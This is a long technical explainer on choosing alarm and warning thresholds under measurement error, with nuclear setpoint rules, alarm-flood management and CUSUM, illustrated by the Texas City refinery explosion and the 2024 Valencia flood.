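In another example, the error is known only roughly. A laboratory screens animal samples for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally, so the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre instead of zero. The laboratory wants to be 95% sure before it calls a sample suspect. Ten test samples gave a standard deviation of 0.20, but ten are too few for a precise estimate. The laboratory therefore multiplies 0.20 by 1.83 instead of the usual 1.64, adds the result to the limit, and treats samples as suspect from 2.37.

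Guard bands cause more good items to be rejected, as OIML calculates for a factory that makes precision resistors. Of every 100 resistors, 10 don't meet the specification. The factory tests them with a meter whose error is a third as large as the variation between resistors, and uses a narrow guard band of half the meter's error. It catches 9 of the 10 bad resistors but also rejects 7 of the 90 good ones, a false alarm rate of about 8%. The false alarm ratio is 44%, because 7 of the 16 rejected resistors were good.

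In a second example, 4.2% of a manufacturer's ball bearings wobble more than the permitted 2 micrometres. The manufacturer wants at most 0.1% of its output to be bad bearings that pass inspection, so it rejects anything measured above 1.7 micrometres. This limit also rejects good bearings amounting to 7.5% of output. That figure is 75 of every 1,000 bearings made, according to OIML's formula, although OIML's text describes it as 75 of every 1,000 that fail inspection. About 116 of every 1,000 bearings made fail, so nearly two thirds of the rejected bearings are good, rather than the 7.5% the text implies.

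A better instrument reduces both kinds of mistake. An OIML example compares two instruments used without a guard band on the same production line, one with five times the error of the other. With the better instrument, wrong acceptances fall from about 0.1% of items to 0.04%, and wrong rejections from 1.5% to 0.07%.

### Trip setpoints in nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor, or *trips* it, when a measurement such as pressure passes a set value. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Regulatory Guide 1.105, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), explains how to choose that value. The guide endorses an industry standard, ANSI/ISA 67.04.01-2018, but plants may use another method if they can justify it.

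The calculation starts from the *analytical limit*, the value at which the plant's safety analysis assumes protection will begin. Engineers then estimate the *total loop uncertainty*, the error of the whole chain from the sensor to the trip, including the error of the equipment used to calibrate the instruments. They combine independent random errors, typically by root sum of squares, and add biases and correlated errors directly. Moving back from the analytical limit by this total gives the *limiting trip setpoint*, the last acceptable trigger value.

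Earlier editions of the standard described how to combine the errors but didn't specify how cautious each estimate had to be. The 2018 edition requires a range that covers 95% of a random error's values, with 95% confidence that it does. The confidence level is needed because engineers estimate the range from a limited number of measurements. If they have too few measurements for a statistical estimate, they must choose an upper bound and document why they chose it.

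This requirement can change the margin substantially. Suppose the flood office compared its gauge with a surveyor's pole ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.10 m. Only errors in one direction can hide a flood, so the office needs a one-sided multiplier. For ten measurements, standard statistical tables give 2.91 for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, which makes the margin 0.29 m. With hundreds of comparisons, the multiplier would approach 1.64 and the margin 0.16 m. The office could therefore raise its trigger by 0.13 m by checking its existing gauge more often.

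Instruments also drift between calibrations. In an NRC example, a transmitter's maker allows for a drift of 0.25% of its range every six months, and the plant calibrates the transmitter every 24 months. If the drift always goes in the same direction, it adds up to 1.0% over the four periods. If each period's drift is independent of the others, the root sum of squares is 0.5%. On a flood gauge with a 5 m range, those totals would be 0.05 m and 0.025 m.

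A larger drift allowance is safer for the margin, but a smaller one is safer for recognising a faulty instrument at the next calibration. The *as-found tolerance* is the range in which technicians should find the setting, and a wide range could hide a fault. A cautious plant could therefore use 1.0% for the margin and 0.5% for the check. The tolerance applies in both directions, so a setting that has drifted too far in the safe direction is also a warning. If the setting is outside the range, the plant must find out whether the instrument still works properly before returning it to service.

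The NRC made these rules stricter after problems at working plants. Many older plants had set their permitted values without a consistent analysis of instrument error. When they introduced formal calculations, the results conflicted with the settings in their calibration procedures.

### What each method guarantees

OIML's rule starts from a reading and caps the chance that the true value is over the limit, while the NRC's starts from a true value at the limit and requires the instrument to trip with high probability. The two chances of error are equal only if nearby levels were equally likely beforehand. For the river that varies around 2.5 m, a reading of 3.87 m meant a 3% chance that the water had reached 4.00 m, but if the water is at 4.00 m, the chance of a reading below 3.87 m is 10%. Like a fixed false alarm rate, the NRC's version needs no base rate, so it suits rare disasters.

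The table applies the rules to the flood gauge, assuming that its bias is zero and its random error really is 0.10 m. A river at 3.75 m is high but still 0.25 m below the top of the embankment.

| Rule | Trigger | Readings that miss a river at 4.00 m | Readings that raise an alert at 3.75 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 4.00 m | 50% | 0.6% |
| 10% chance of exceedance | 3.87 m | 10% | 12% |
| 95% coverage, error well known | 3.84 m | 5% | 18% |
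| Guard band of two standard deviations | 3.80 m | 2.3% | 31% |
| 95% coverage with 95% confidence, from ten checks | 3.71 m | 0.2% | 66% |

The strictest rule rarely misses, but it raises an alert most of the time on a river that is still within its banks. A nuclear plant can often tolerate such a margin because it normally operates far from the limit, but a town whose river often reaches 3.75 m can't. OIML treats the balance between the two mistakes as a business or policy decision based on their costs. The NRC's guide sets no limit on needless trips, so a plant has to control them by running further from the setpoint or using more accurate instruments.

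### When a reading is converted from another quantity

The calculations so far used one error for all water levels. This is often wrong for converted readings, such as a river's flow calculated from its level. The curve for this conversion, called a *rating curve*, typically has the form:

flow = *a* × (depth)^*b*

Hydrologists fit *a* and *b* to direct measurements of flow. Most of these come from ordinary days, because large floods are rare and measuring flow during one is dangerous. For the floods that matter most, the office may have to extend the curve well beyond its data.

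Suppose most of the measurements were made near a depth of 1.5 m, where the curve is accurate, and *b* is 1.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The uncertainty in *b* causes an error in the flow of about 3% at 2 m, 10% at 4 m and about 15% at 6 m. The real error may be larger, because a river that spills onto its flood plain no longer follows the curve that described it between its banks.

If a flow of 200 cubic metres a second would endanger a bridge downstream, an office that accepts a 10% chance that the true flow is above that limit, and assumes the 3% error from ordinary days, will set its trigger at 193. With the 10% error that applies near the limit, the trigger should be 177. If the danger depends on the water level, as at an embankment, a trigger in metres is better because it avoids the conversion to flow.

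### Texas City

Industrial instruments often convert one quantity into another too, and one such conversion contributed to the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005. The explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 others, according to *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, a case summary by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board.

Workers were restarting a distillation tower 52 m tall. According to the CSB's final report (2007), the tower's level transmitter covered only a short span within the bottom 2.7 m. It worked by weighing a metal body that hung in the liquid. As the liquid rose around the body, buoyancy made it lighter, and the transmitter converted the change in weight into a level. The conversion depended on the liquid's density. Once the liquid covered the body, a further rise didn't change the weight, so the reading depended on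 density alone.

The night shift filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%, although the written procedure specified 50%. Operators often did this because the level tended to drop during a restart. By then the true level was about 4 m, above the transmitter's range. An alarm set at 72% went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the accident. Nobody noticed that a second alarm, with its own switch, had failed to sound at about 78%.

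The day shift began adding more liquid just before 10 a.m. with the outlet valve closed. A faulty flow meter showed liquid leaving the tower when little or none was. As the burners heated the liquid, it became less dense and the level reading began to fall. The CSB's tests showed that the transmitter, when covered, would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. The hot liquid had about 0.55 times the density of water, which gives a reading of 78%. At 1:04 p.m. the display showed 78%, or 2.4 m of liquid, while the tower held 48 m. The tower then overflowed through its relief valves into a drum with an open stack, and a cloud of vapour from the stack exploded at about 1:20 p.m.

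No reasonable margin could have covered an error of more than 45 m. The error came from the transmitter's calibration, which someone could have checked on paper. It was set for a density of 0.8, and nobody had updated the transmitter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. Even a current sheet might not have helped, because technicians didn't usually receive the sheets, which were kept in an engineer's office.

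The transmitter was only one of several causes. The first alarm had worked, but it had been on for ten hours in a plant where operators were used to running the tower too full. A correctly calibrated transmitter would have stayed at 100%. Operators still could not have seen how far the liquid was above the transmitter's range, but the reading would not have falsely suggested that the level was falling. In its preliminary findings, the CSB concluded that BP should not have started the tower while the level indicator, the level alarm and a control valve were faulty.

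### Two out of three

One common defence against a bad sensor is to install three and act when at least two of them agree. In *two-out-of-three voting*, a single sensor that fails to respond can't block an alert, and a single sensor that gives a false reading can't cause one. If each sensor fails to respond with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two fail is:

3*p*² − 2*p*³

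Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real events and gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless occasions. The last column assumes that a tenth of each sensor's misses come from a fault that disables all the sensors at once.

| Rule for raising an alert | Misses, independent faults | False alarms, independent faults | Misses, one tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% | 0.11% |
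| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% | 1.9% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.12% |

Two sensors can reduce either misses or false alarms, but they double the other. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both by a factor of more than 30, as long as the faults are independent. If a tenth of the misses are shared, voting reduces misses by a factor of only eight, and most of the remaining misses come from the shared fault. Adding more sensors of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 0.1%.

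Shared errors limit accuracy in the same way. With three gauges, at least two pass the trigger whenever the middle reading does, and the random error of the middle reading is about two thirds of a single gauge's. But if the flood office put three gauges side by side, the same waves would reach all of them, and they would be equally far from the embankment. Only the sensor and transmission errors would shrink, so the total error would fall from 0.101 m to 0.097 m and the trigger would hardly move.

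At Texas City, some faults affected more than one instrument. Leaking valves kept technicians from removing the transmitter for repair, and the same valves probably kept them from cleaning the sight glass, a window through which operators could have seen the level. Operators told the CSB that for years the glass had been too dirty to use. The separate alarm switch had leaking valves too. BP replaced the valves on the transmitter and sight glass before the restart, but left the transmitter's repair until afterwards to save time. Instrument technicians had begun to check the critical alarms when a supervisor told them there was no time to continue. His decision left several instruments unchecked, but he then signed the checks off as complete.

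Regular tests can miss a fault if they all skip the same part. An alarm on the drum that received the overflow relied on a float, which technicians tested every six months by pushing it up with a rod. The float had a hole in it and was full of liquid, but the rod lifted it anyway, so the test could not have revealed the hole. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid in the alarm's chamber, which would have tested whether the float rose with it.

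Three transmitters calibrated from the same 1975 data sheet would all have shown 78%, and their agreement would have made the reading more convincing. A different kind of sensor offers better protection, even if it isn't very accurate. For example, an instrument that calculated the level from the pressure difference between the top and bottom of the tower would also have needed the liquid's density. Set for a density of 0.8, it would have shown roughly 33 m instead of 48 m. That is a large error, but 33 m is still far above any normal level.

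## Reducing false alarms from repeated noisy readings

A margin that makes a false alarm unlikely on one reading can be far too small for a system that takes millions of them. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, gives the extreme example of a proposed data centre in space with 100,000 telemetry channels. Testing each channel once a second makes 8.64 billion tests a day. If the system sent an alert whenever a reading was more than three standard deviations from its expected value, noise alone would cause about 23 million false alerts a day. Reducing that to an average of one every ten days requires a false-alert probability of about 1 in 86 billion per test. For normally distributed noise, that requires a threshold of 6.8 standard deviations.

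Such a high trigger is slow to catch small faults. A fault that shifts a channel's readings by five standard deviations would raise an alert after about half a minute on average. A shift of three would take nearly four hours, and a shift of one about nine years. Nobody could check the trigger against experience either, because a single healthy channel should pass it only once in about 2,700 years. Real noise often produces more extreme readings than a bell curve predicts, so the true number of false alerts could be much higher.

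The usual remedies combine several readings, which allows a lower trigger but takes time.

### Moving averages

A *moving average* replaces each reading with the average of the last few. If the noise is independent between readings, averaging divides it by the square root of the number of readings, so averaging four halves it. When the flood office's river is at 3.6 m, averaging four readings cuts the chance of a false crossing of the 3.7 m trigger from 16% to 2.3%.

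The delay comes from old readings still in the average. If the river jumps from 3.5 m to 3.8 m, the next four averages, ignoring noise, are 3.58, 3.65, 3.73 and 3.80 m, so the alert comes on the third reading. With a reading every 15 minutes, that is half an hour later than without averaging. In a steady rise, the average lags by one and a half readings, or 0.19 m if the river is rising by 0.5 m an hour.

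Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, calculates the trade-off between accuracy and delay for normal readings that average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and faulty readings that average 3 with a standard deviation of 2. If the alarm uses the average of two readings, and its threshold is set so that the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates are equal, both rates are 7.9% and a fault takes 1.3 readings to raise the alarm. Averaging eight readings lowers both rates to about 0.3% but increases the delay to 3.1 readings.

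In a plant, averaging a signal can also affect any valve or pump that the signal controls. Control Global's *How to reduce alarm chatter* (2016) warns that filtering the measurement itself changes how the controls respond.

### Deadbands

A *deadband* is a gap between the value that switches an alarm on and the value that switches it off. It stops an alarm from *chattering*, or going on and off repeatedly, when the true state is close to the trigger. The two main guides to industrial alarms, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation and EEMUA 191 from an association of equipment users, suggest a deadband for each type of signal, as a percentage of its operating range. They also suggest delays for switching an alarm on or off. Naghoosi (2011), in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering*, gives the values from the editions then in force:

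| Signal | Deadband | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | 5% | 15 seconds |
| Level | 5% | 60 seconds |
| Pressure | 2% | 15 seconds |
| Temperature | 1% | 60 seconds |

On a flood gauge with a 5 m range, a 5% deadband is 0.25 m, so an alert that goes on at 3.7 m goes off below 3.45 m. With the river at 3.6 m, the deadband cuts the number of separate false alerts from about 13 a day to between four and five. But each one lasts longer, so the alert is on 70% of the time instead of 16%. A real crossing still raises the alert as quickly as before, provided that the deadband applies only to switching off.

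If a deadband is too wide, the alarm may never clear. In an example from Control Global, a flow meter has a range of 100,000, the process normally runs at 68,000, and the alarm goes on at 69,000. A 2% deadband is 2,000, so the alarm clears only below 67,000. Because the normal flow is higher than that, the alarm stays on after one brief excursion and can't signal the next one. With the 5% deadband that the standards suggest for flow, the alarm would clear only below 64,000. Control Global recommends setting the deadband in the signal's own units where the control system allows it.

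An *off-delay* keeps the alarm on until the readings have stayed below the trigger for a set time, rather than until they fall a set distance below it. It doesn't slow the first alarm, but it can leave a false alarm on for so long that operators miss a real one.

### On-delays

An *on-delay* raises an alarm only after several consecutive readings beyond the trigger. Let *q* be the chance that any one reading passes the trigger, and suppose that readings are independent. To get *n* in a row, the system first has to get *n* − 1 in a row and then take one more reading. With probability *q* that reading completes the run, and otherwise the count starts again from zero. If *W*ₙ is the average wait in readings, then:

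*W*ₙ = *W*ₙ₋₁ + 1 + (1 − *q*)*W*ₙ

Solving this step by step from *W*₀ = 0 gives 1/*q* for one reading, 1/*q* + 1/*q*² for two, and in general:

*W*ₙ = (*q*⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ (1 − *q*)

Suppose the river is below the trigger and noise pushes 5% of readings above it. An alert based on single readings gives a false alarm once in 20 readings, or every five hours. If the office waits for three readings in a row above the trigger, a false alarm comes once in about 8,400 readings, or every 88 days. But if the river has risen exactly to the trigger, so that half the readings are above it, the average wait for an alert increases from 2 readings (half an hour) to 14 (three and a half hours).

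A 10-second on-delay can hold up an alarm for much longer than the ten seconds or so that, according to Adnan, many people expect. By the formula, with one reading a second, a fault that pushes 99% of readings over the trigger takes 10.6 seconds to raise the alarm. If the fault pushes only half of them over, the alarm takes 34 minutes, because every reading below the trigger resets the count. Lengthening a delay to remove the last few false alarms can therefore hide marginal faults almost completely. Control Global calls extending a delay from five seconds to five minutes a frequent mistake.

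On-delays work much better than high triggers for the orbital data centre. If an alert needs three consecutive readings on the same side of normal, the trigger can drop from 6.8 to 3.6 standard deviations with the same number of false alerts. A shift of three standard deviations then takes about a minute to detect instead of nearly four hours, but a shift of one standard deviation still takes almost three months.

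A less strict version raises the alarm when, for example, three of the last five readings pass the trigger, so that one low reading doesn't restart the count. The quality-control rules Western Electric published in 1956 included tests of this kind. Adnan compared the three-of-five rule with a five-of-five rule on a flow signal from an oil-sands plant, using the same trigger for both. The three-of-five rule detected the fault in 4 readings instead of 6, but its false alarm rate was 4.7% instead of 1.2%.

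### Designing with three measures

Comparing these remedies takes at least three measures. In *Design and Analysis of Improved Alarm Delay-Timers*, Zang, Yang and Huang use three from a 2012 paper by Xu and colleagues. Here, the false alarm rate is the share of normal readings during which the alarm is on, and the missed alarm rate is the share of faulty readings during which it is off. The average alarm delay is the mean detection delay.

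Adnan uses the three measures to choose a trigger and a delay from past records:

1. For each length of delay, find the trigger at which the false alarm rate and the missed alarm rate are equal.
2. Find the shortest delay that keeps both rates within their limits.
3. Find the longest delay that keeps the average detection delay within its limit.
4. Choose any delay between the two. If the shortest acceptable delay is longer than the longest, no setting meets all the limits.

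For the oil-sands flow signal, which arrives once a second, Adnan limited each error rate to 2% and detection time to 8 seconds. The best trigger was about 34, compared with a normal average of 32.8. The delay applied to switching the alarm both on and off. The last column below, added to Adnan's figures, shows the results of applying the waiting formula to bell-curve noise with the signal's average and spread.

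| Consecutive readings | False and missed alarm rates | Average delay after first faulty reading | Separate false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.19% | 1.3 seconds | 1,200 |
| 3 | 0.64% | 2.8 seconds | 150 |
| 4 | 0.11% | 4.4 seconds | 19 |
| 5 | 0.02% | 6.4 seconds | 2 |

Delays of three, four and five readings all meet the limits, but an operator would notice the difference between 150 false alarms a day and two. A signal that arrives every second has 86,400 chances a day to go wrong, so even a rate of 0.64% can produce many false alarms. A limit on the false alarm rate of a fast signal should therefore be checked against the number of alarms it allows each day.

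The procedure also treats a false reading and a missed one as equally bad, which few cost-loss ratios would justify. Its first step could instead weight the two errors to match the cost-loss ratio.

Suitable settings depend on which fault the designer wants to detect. In a second example, a pressure signal sampled once a minute had three faults, one milder than the others. A trigger of 11.3 with a three-reading delay suited one of the larger faults, but would have taken 17 minutes to detect the mild one. Designing for the mild fault lowered the trigger to 10.5 and cut the detection time to a little over 3 minutes. Adnan concludes that settings chosen for the least obvious fault will usually work for the others.

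### Adding up small deviations

An on-delay counts how many readings pass the trigger but ignores by how much. It also discards its count whenever a reading falls short. The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) algorithm, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the deviations instead. To watch for an upward shift, it updates the total after each reading:

new total = old total + (reading − normal average) − allowance

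A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart subtracts the normal average and a fixed allowance from each reading, then adds the result to a running total. The total resets to zero if it becomes negative, and an alarm goes off when it passes a set level. The allowance is usually half the shift that the designer wants to detect, so noise around the normal average tends to pull the total down and a real shift pushes it up.

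Suppose the flood office compares its gauge with a second one every day to find out whether it has slipped. The difference normally averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. The office wants to detect a slip of 0.10 m, so it sets the allowance at 0.05 m and the alarm level at 0.50 m. In this made-up run, the gauge slips after day 3:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
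| Difference (m) | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Total (m) | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.52 |

The alarm goes off on day 10, the seventh day after the slip. No single difference came near 0.30 m, so a three-standard-deviation limit would not have triggered an alarm.

Statisticians compare such rules by their *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a shift. For CUSUM there is a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund, accurate to within about 10% here. With everything in standard deviations, let Δ be the shift minus the allowance, and *b* the alarm level plus 1.17:

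average run length ≈ (*e*^(−2Δ*b*) + 2Δ*b* − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

When Δ is zero, the run length is *b*². The table compares the office's CUSUM with two other rules. One is a limit of three standard deviations on single readings. The other is an on-delay of three readings with a trigger of 1.2 standard deviations, which gives it the same false alarm frequency as the single-reading limit. All three rules detect only upward shifts.

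| Size of shift | Single reading over 3 standard deviations | Three in a row over 1.2 standard deviations | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 740 | 740 | 940 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 160 | 92 | 38 |
| 1 standard deviation | 44 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 standard deviations | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| 3 standard deviations | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation more than four times as fast as the simple limit, with fewer false alarms. On the orbital data centre's channels, a CUSUM with the same false alert budget would detect that shift in less than a minute, while a limit on single readings would take nine years. For a shift of three standard deviations or more, the simple limit is faster because it can trigger on one reading.

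It makes sense to combine alarms that sound immediately with alarms that wait for repeated readings. Turyshev proposes layering fixed limits for immediate safety, persistence and rate-of-change checks to protect components, combinations of channels for diagnosis, and fleet-wide comparisons to predict wear. Zang and colleagues modify an ordinary on-delay, which waits for several consecutive readings past the trigger, so that a single reading beyond the normal range raises the alarm at once. If faulty readings average two standard deviations above normal and the trigger is halfway between, this shortens the average wait only from 4.3 readings to 3.8. The gain is much larger for a sudden, severe fault, which raises the alarm on the first reading instead of the third.

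### When the formulas fail

All these calculations assume that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. But on a river, a strong wind can push up every reading for an hour. Suppose that 5% of readings still pass the trigger by chance, but that after one does, the next has a 50% chance of passing it too. With a three-reading on-delay, the average time between false alarms falls from 8,400 readings to about 160, or from 88 days to less than two.

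Successive readings of Adnan's flow signal are probably correlated. With the trigger one standard deviation above the normal average and a delay of five readings, independent bell-curve noise would give a false alarm rate of about 0.01%. Adnan reports a rate of 1.23% for the real signal, more than a hundred times as high. If the excess is due to correlated readings, the daily counts calculated for that signal are unreliable too. Moving averages also create correlation, because successive averages share most of their readings, so adding an on-delay to a smoothed signal reduces false alarms less than the formula suggests. It is safer to count the alarms that the proposed rule gives on a long record of normal readings, or to take readings far enough apart for the noise to change.

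A second problem is that normal readings can differ between operating states. A pressure that is routine while a plant is starting up may signal a fault in steady running, and Control Global warns that settings that remove false alarms in one state can mask real ones in another. Engineers can keep separate settings for each operating mode if the system can tell which mode it is in. Naghoosi describes a more ambitious method that refits a statistical model to the signal and recalculates the deadband at every alarm. The fitting has to run all the time, and operators may not welcome an alarm whose settings keep changing.

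Some signals change too often for either approach. In *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System*, Joshi, Gormley and colleagues (2025) looked for outbreaks and reporting errors in data on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Their alerts compared each figure with a moving baseline, but the volume and quality of the data fluctuated so much that they found no method that worked without constant retuning. When reviewers found nothing of interest on a given day, they couldn't tell whether nothing unusual was happening in public health or the thresholds were wrong.

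The third problem is a baseline estimated from too few readings. If the flood office estimates the normal difference between its gauges from 16 daily comparisons, the estimate has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation. There is about a 16% chance that it is too low by at least that much. If it is too low by exactly that much, CUSUM adds up the error day after day, as it would a small permanent slip. The time between false alarms then falls from 940 days to about 140, while for the three-standard-deviation limit it falls from 740 to about 340. CUSUM is more sensitive to small baseline errors for the same reason it is better at finding small faults. If all the baselines in the orbital data centre were off by a quarter of a standard deviation, its CUSUM alerts would rise from one every ten days to more than 3,000 a day.

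The spread is also hard to estimate. With ten readings, the estimated standard deviation is at least 20% too low about one time in four. A limit set at three estimated standard deviations is then at 2.4 true standard deviations or less, and false alarms come at least once in 120 readings instead of once in 740. With 100 readings, an error that large is very rare. An office with only a few readings can use a larger multiplier, as nuclear plants do for their trip setpoints, and lower it as it collects more.

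### How many alarms an operator can handle

The number of false alarms that a system can afford depends on the people who have to respond. Naghoosi gives the alarm rates for one operator from the ISA standard, whose edition at the time dated from 2009 and which ISA has since revised:

| Average for one operator | Very likely to be acceptable | Maximum manageable |
|---|---|---|
| Per day | 150 | 300 |
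| Per hour | 6 | 12 |
| Per 10 minutes | 1 | 2 |

The oil-sands flow signal with a three-reading delay met all of Adnan's limits, yet it alone would fill an operator's acceptable alarm load. It is therefore better to decide how many false alarms an operator can accept and then calculate the trigger from that number. Suppose one operator watches 1,000 signals that each arrive once a second, and the plant allows 50 false alarms a day in total. Each signal can then cause one false alarm every 20 days. If the noise is independent, that requires a trigger of about 4.9 standard deviations on single readings, or 2.4 with a three-reading delay.

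Many plants have far exceeded these levels. Adnan quotes a survey that found averages of 36 alarms an hour in oil and gas, 54 in petrochemicals and 48 in power generation, against an EEMUA benchmark of no more than 6. About 35% of alarms were high priority, compared with a recommended 5%, so the priority labels did little to help operators choose what to deal with first.

An acceptable average can also hide short periods when nobody could keep up. Before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in about ten minutes. Deadbands and on-delays do little about such an *alarm flood*, which Adnan defines as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, because many of the alarms are true but result from one fault that affects dozens of connected measurements. Reducing the number of alarms in a flood requires grouping related alarms or suppressing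 those that follow from one already on the screen.

Another option is to drop the threshold and rank the readings. Joshi's team had tens of thousands of alerts a day, and its reviewers gave up on them and went back to browsing the data by hand. The new system scores each data point by how far it is from what reviewers would expect and lists the most surprising first, so reviewers can stop when they run out of time or the items stop being interesting. Joshi and colleagues report that reviewers worked 54 times as fast over a three-month trial. That figure overstates the benefit of ranking, since reviewers using the old system were mostly browsing by hand by then. Reviewers may also never look at an item far down the list, so ranking suits a daily review of data better than monitoring a rising river, where someone has to act as soon as the danger appears.

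## Allowing for old readings and slow responses

Moving averages, on-delays and running totals all delay a real alert, and more time passes while the reading reaches the office, someone checks it and decides what to do, and people leave. The flood office's trigger of 3.87 m allows for gauge error but not for any of these delays. A river rising by 0.5 m an hour takes only 16 minutes to get from 3.87 m to the top of the embankment.

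### Adding up the delays

A *delay budget* lists every stage between a change in the true state and the end of the response. The figures below, in minutes, are invented for the flood office.

| Stage | Typical | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next reading (one every 15 minutes) | 8 | 15 |
| Transmission | 2 | 5 |
| Validation by a technician | 10 | 20 |
| Decision to warn | 10 | 20 |
| Response (people leave) | 45 | 60 |
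| Total | 75 | 120 |

For a steady rise, the margin is the rate of rise multiplied by the total delay. At 0.5 m an hour, that is 0.63 m for the typical delays and 1.0 m for the slow ones. Adding 0.13 m to each margin for gauge error gives a trigger of 3.24 m for the typical delays and 2.87 m for the slow ones.

The slow column is the safer choice because delays often peak together, while independent gauge errors rarely do. The storm that raises the river also cuts power lines and overloads the office with calls. In MITECO's *Los protocolos de comunicación y avisos de la información hidrológica* (2025), a set of slides from Spain's environment ministry, the region of Castilla-La Mancha complains about warnings that reach its emergency service only by email, which it considers insufficient because so many emails and calls arrive in an emergency.

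A trigger of 2.87 m would cause many false alarms, since a river that varies around 2.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m is above it 23% of the time. The office can avoid most of them by using the current rate of rise instead of assuming the worst one. It then warns when:

reading + rate of rise × total delay > 3.87 m

With a delay of two hours, a steady river at 3.2 m causes no alert, but a river at 2.9 m that is rising by 0.5 m an hour does. However, noise affects a rate even more than a level. If each reading has a random error of 0.10 m, a rate calculated from two readings 15 minutes apart has an error of 0.57 m an hour, or 1.1 m over two hours. Using readings an hour apart reduces the two-hour error to 0.28 m, but the office takes longer to notice a sudden rise.

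Shortening any stage by ten minutes saves the same 0.08 m of margin, so the office should start with whichever stage is cheapest to shorten. It can also move the gauge upstream. If water takes 40 minutes to flow from the gauge to the town, the office can subtract 40 minutes from the total. It can similarly subtract the lead time of a forecast.

*Torrential rainfall in Valencia, Spain* (Rombeek, Hrachowitz and Uijlenhoet, 2025) uses a rule of thumb that the interval between readings should be about a quarter of the time the catchment takes to respond to rain. The catchments in the study respond in one to two hours, so they need a reading every 15 to 30 minutes.

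### When the danger keeps doubling

Some dangers, such as epidemics and some flash floods, grow by a constant factor rather than a constant amount. If a quantity doubles every *d* minutes and the total delay is *T* minutes, it will be 2^(*T*/*d*) times as large by the end of the response. To finish before it reaches the limit, the alert has to come at:

trigger = limit × 2^(−*T*/*d*)

A delay of one doubling time halves the trigger, and a delay of five doubling times reduces it to 3% of the limit. An error in the doubling time matters as much as an error in the delay. With a delay of 90 minutes and a doubling time of 30 minutes, the trigger is 12.5% of the limit, but if the quantity actually doubles every 20 minutes, the trigger should be 4.4%. Using the fastest plausible growth rate is therefore safer. The same formula applies to how often a developer should retest an AI model whose abilities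 are growing.

### The Valencia flood of 29 October 2024

Floods around the Spanish city of Valencia killed about 230 people on 29 October 2024. Much of the later dispute concerns the Poyo ravine, which carries water only after rain. The Júcar basin authority (CHJ), a national body that measures the region's rivers, had a sensor where the ravine crosses the A-3 motorway. CHJ converted the sensor's water-level readings into a flow. The regional government's emergency coordination centre received CHJ's figures and issued the flood alerts.

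The ravine flooded twice that day. At 11:40 the flow was 264 cubic metres a second (m³/s). At 12:02 a local police officer radioed that the ravine was full from side to side, according to Infobae's *La jueza de la dana une a la causa comunicaciones de Policía Local* (2026). CHJ emailed the 11:40 figure at 12:07, and the coordination centre issued an alert at 12:20.

The flow then fell, and CHJ reported this in three more emails. A crew of forest firefighters had been reading a painted scale in the ravine. Their leader told the court that they found the water down to about 40 cm, asked for instructions and were sent back to base at about 14:30, according to Onda Cero's *Un bombero forestal de Buñol testifica*. He found this odd because they had bought food and expected to stay all afternoon. The weather service's red warning, its highest level, still had more than three hours to run.

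This account of the afternoon comes mainly from a log that MITECO published. The 17:00 figure comes from the regional government, and the time the operator noticed the rise comes from her testimony.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:13 | CHJ emails a flow of 28.7 m³/s, measured at 15:50 and falling |
| 16:26 | Rain at Chiva, upstream, passes the threshold of 30 mm in an hour |
| 16:57 | Rain at the Poyo sensor passes the same threshold |
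| 17:00 | The crisis meeting is due to start; the flow is above 150 m³/s |
| 17:30 | The flow is back at the level that led to the midday alert |
| About 18:18 | A CHJ operator notices the rise |
| 18:43 | CHJ emails a flow of 1,686 m³/s, measured at 18:40 and rising |
| 18:55 | The sensor sends its last reading, 2,283 m³/s, before the flood destroys it |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends an alert to mobile phones |

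Between 15:50 and 18:40 the flow grew by a factor of 59. That is 5.9 doublings in 170 minutes, or one about every 29 minutes. Growth at this rate would give flows of about 154 m³/s at 17:00, 315 at 17:30 and 2,415 at 18:55, close to the reported figures. The true flows are less certain. CHJ, the basin authority, describes its figures in *Episodio de lluvias y avenidas* (2025) as estimates that it has yet to verify, and converting a level into a flow is least reliable in extreme floods.

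The flow was doubling every 29 minutes, so each hour of delay multiplied it by about 4.2. CHJ's first, second and third flow warnings all arrived in the 18:43 email, as they had in the midday email. Having several warning levels helps only if the warnings arrive separately. Validation takes 25 minutes, so at this doubling time each level has to be at least 1.8 times the one below it. Otherwise the flow will pass the second level before anyone hears that it has passed the first.

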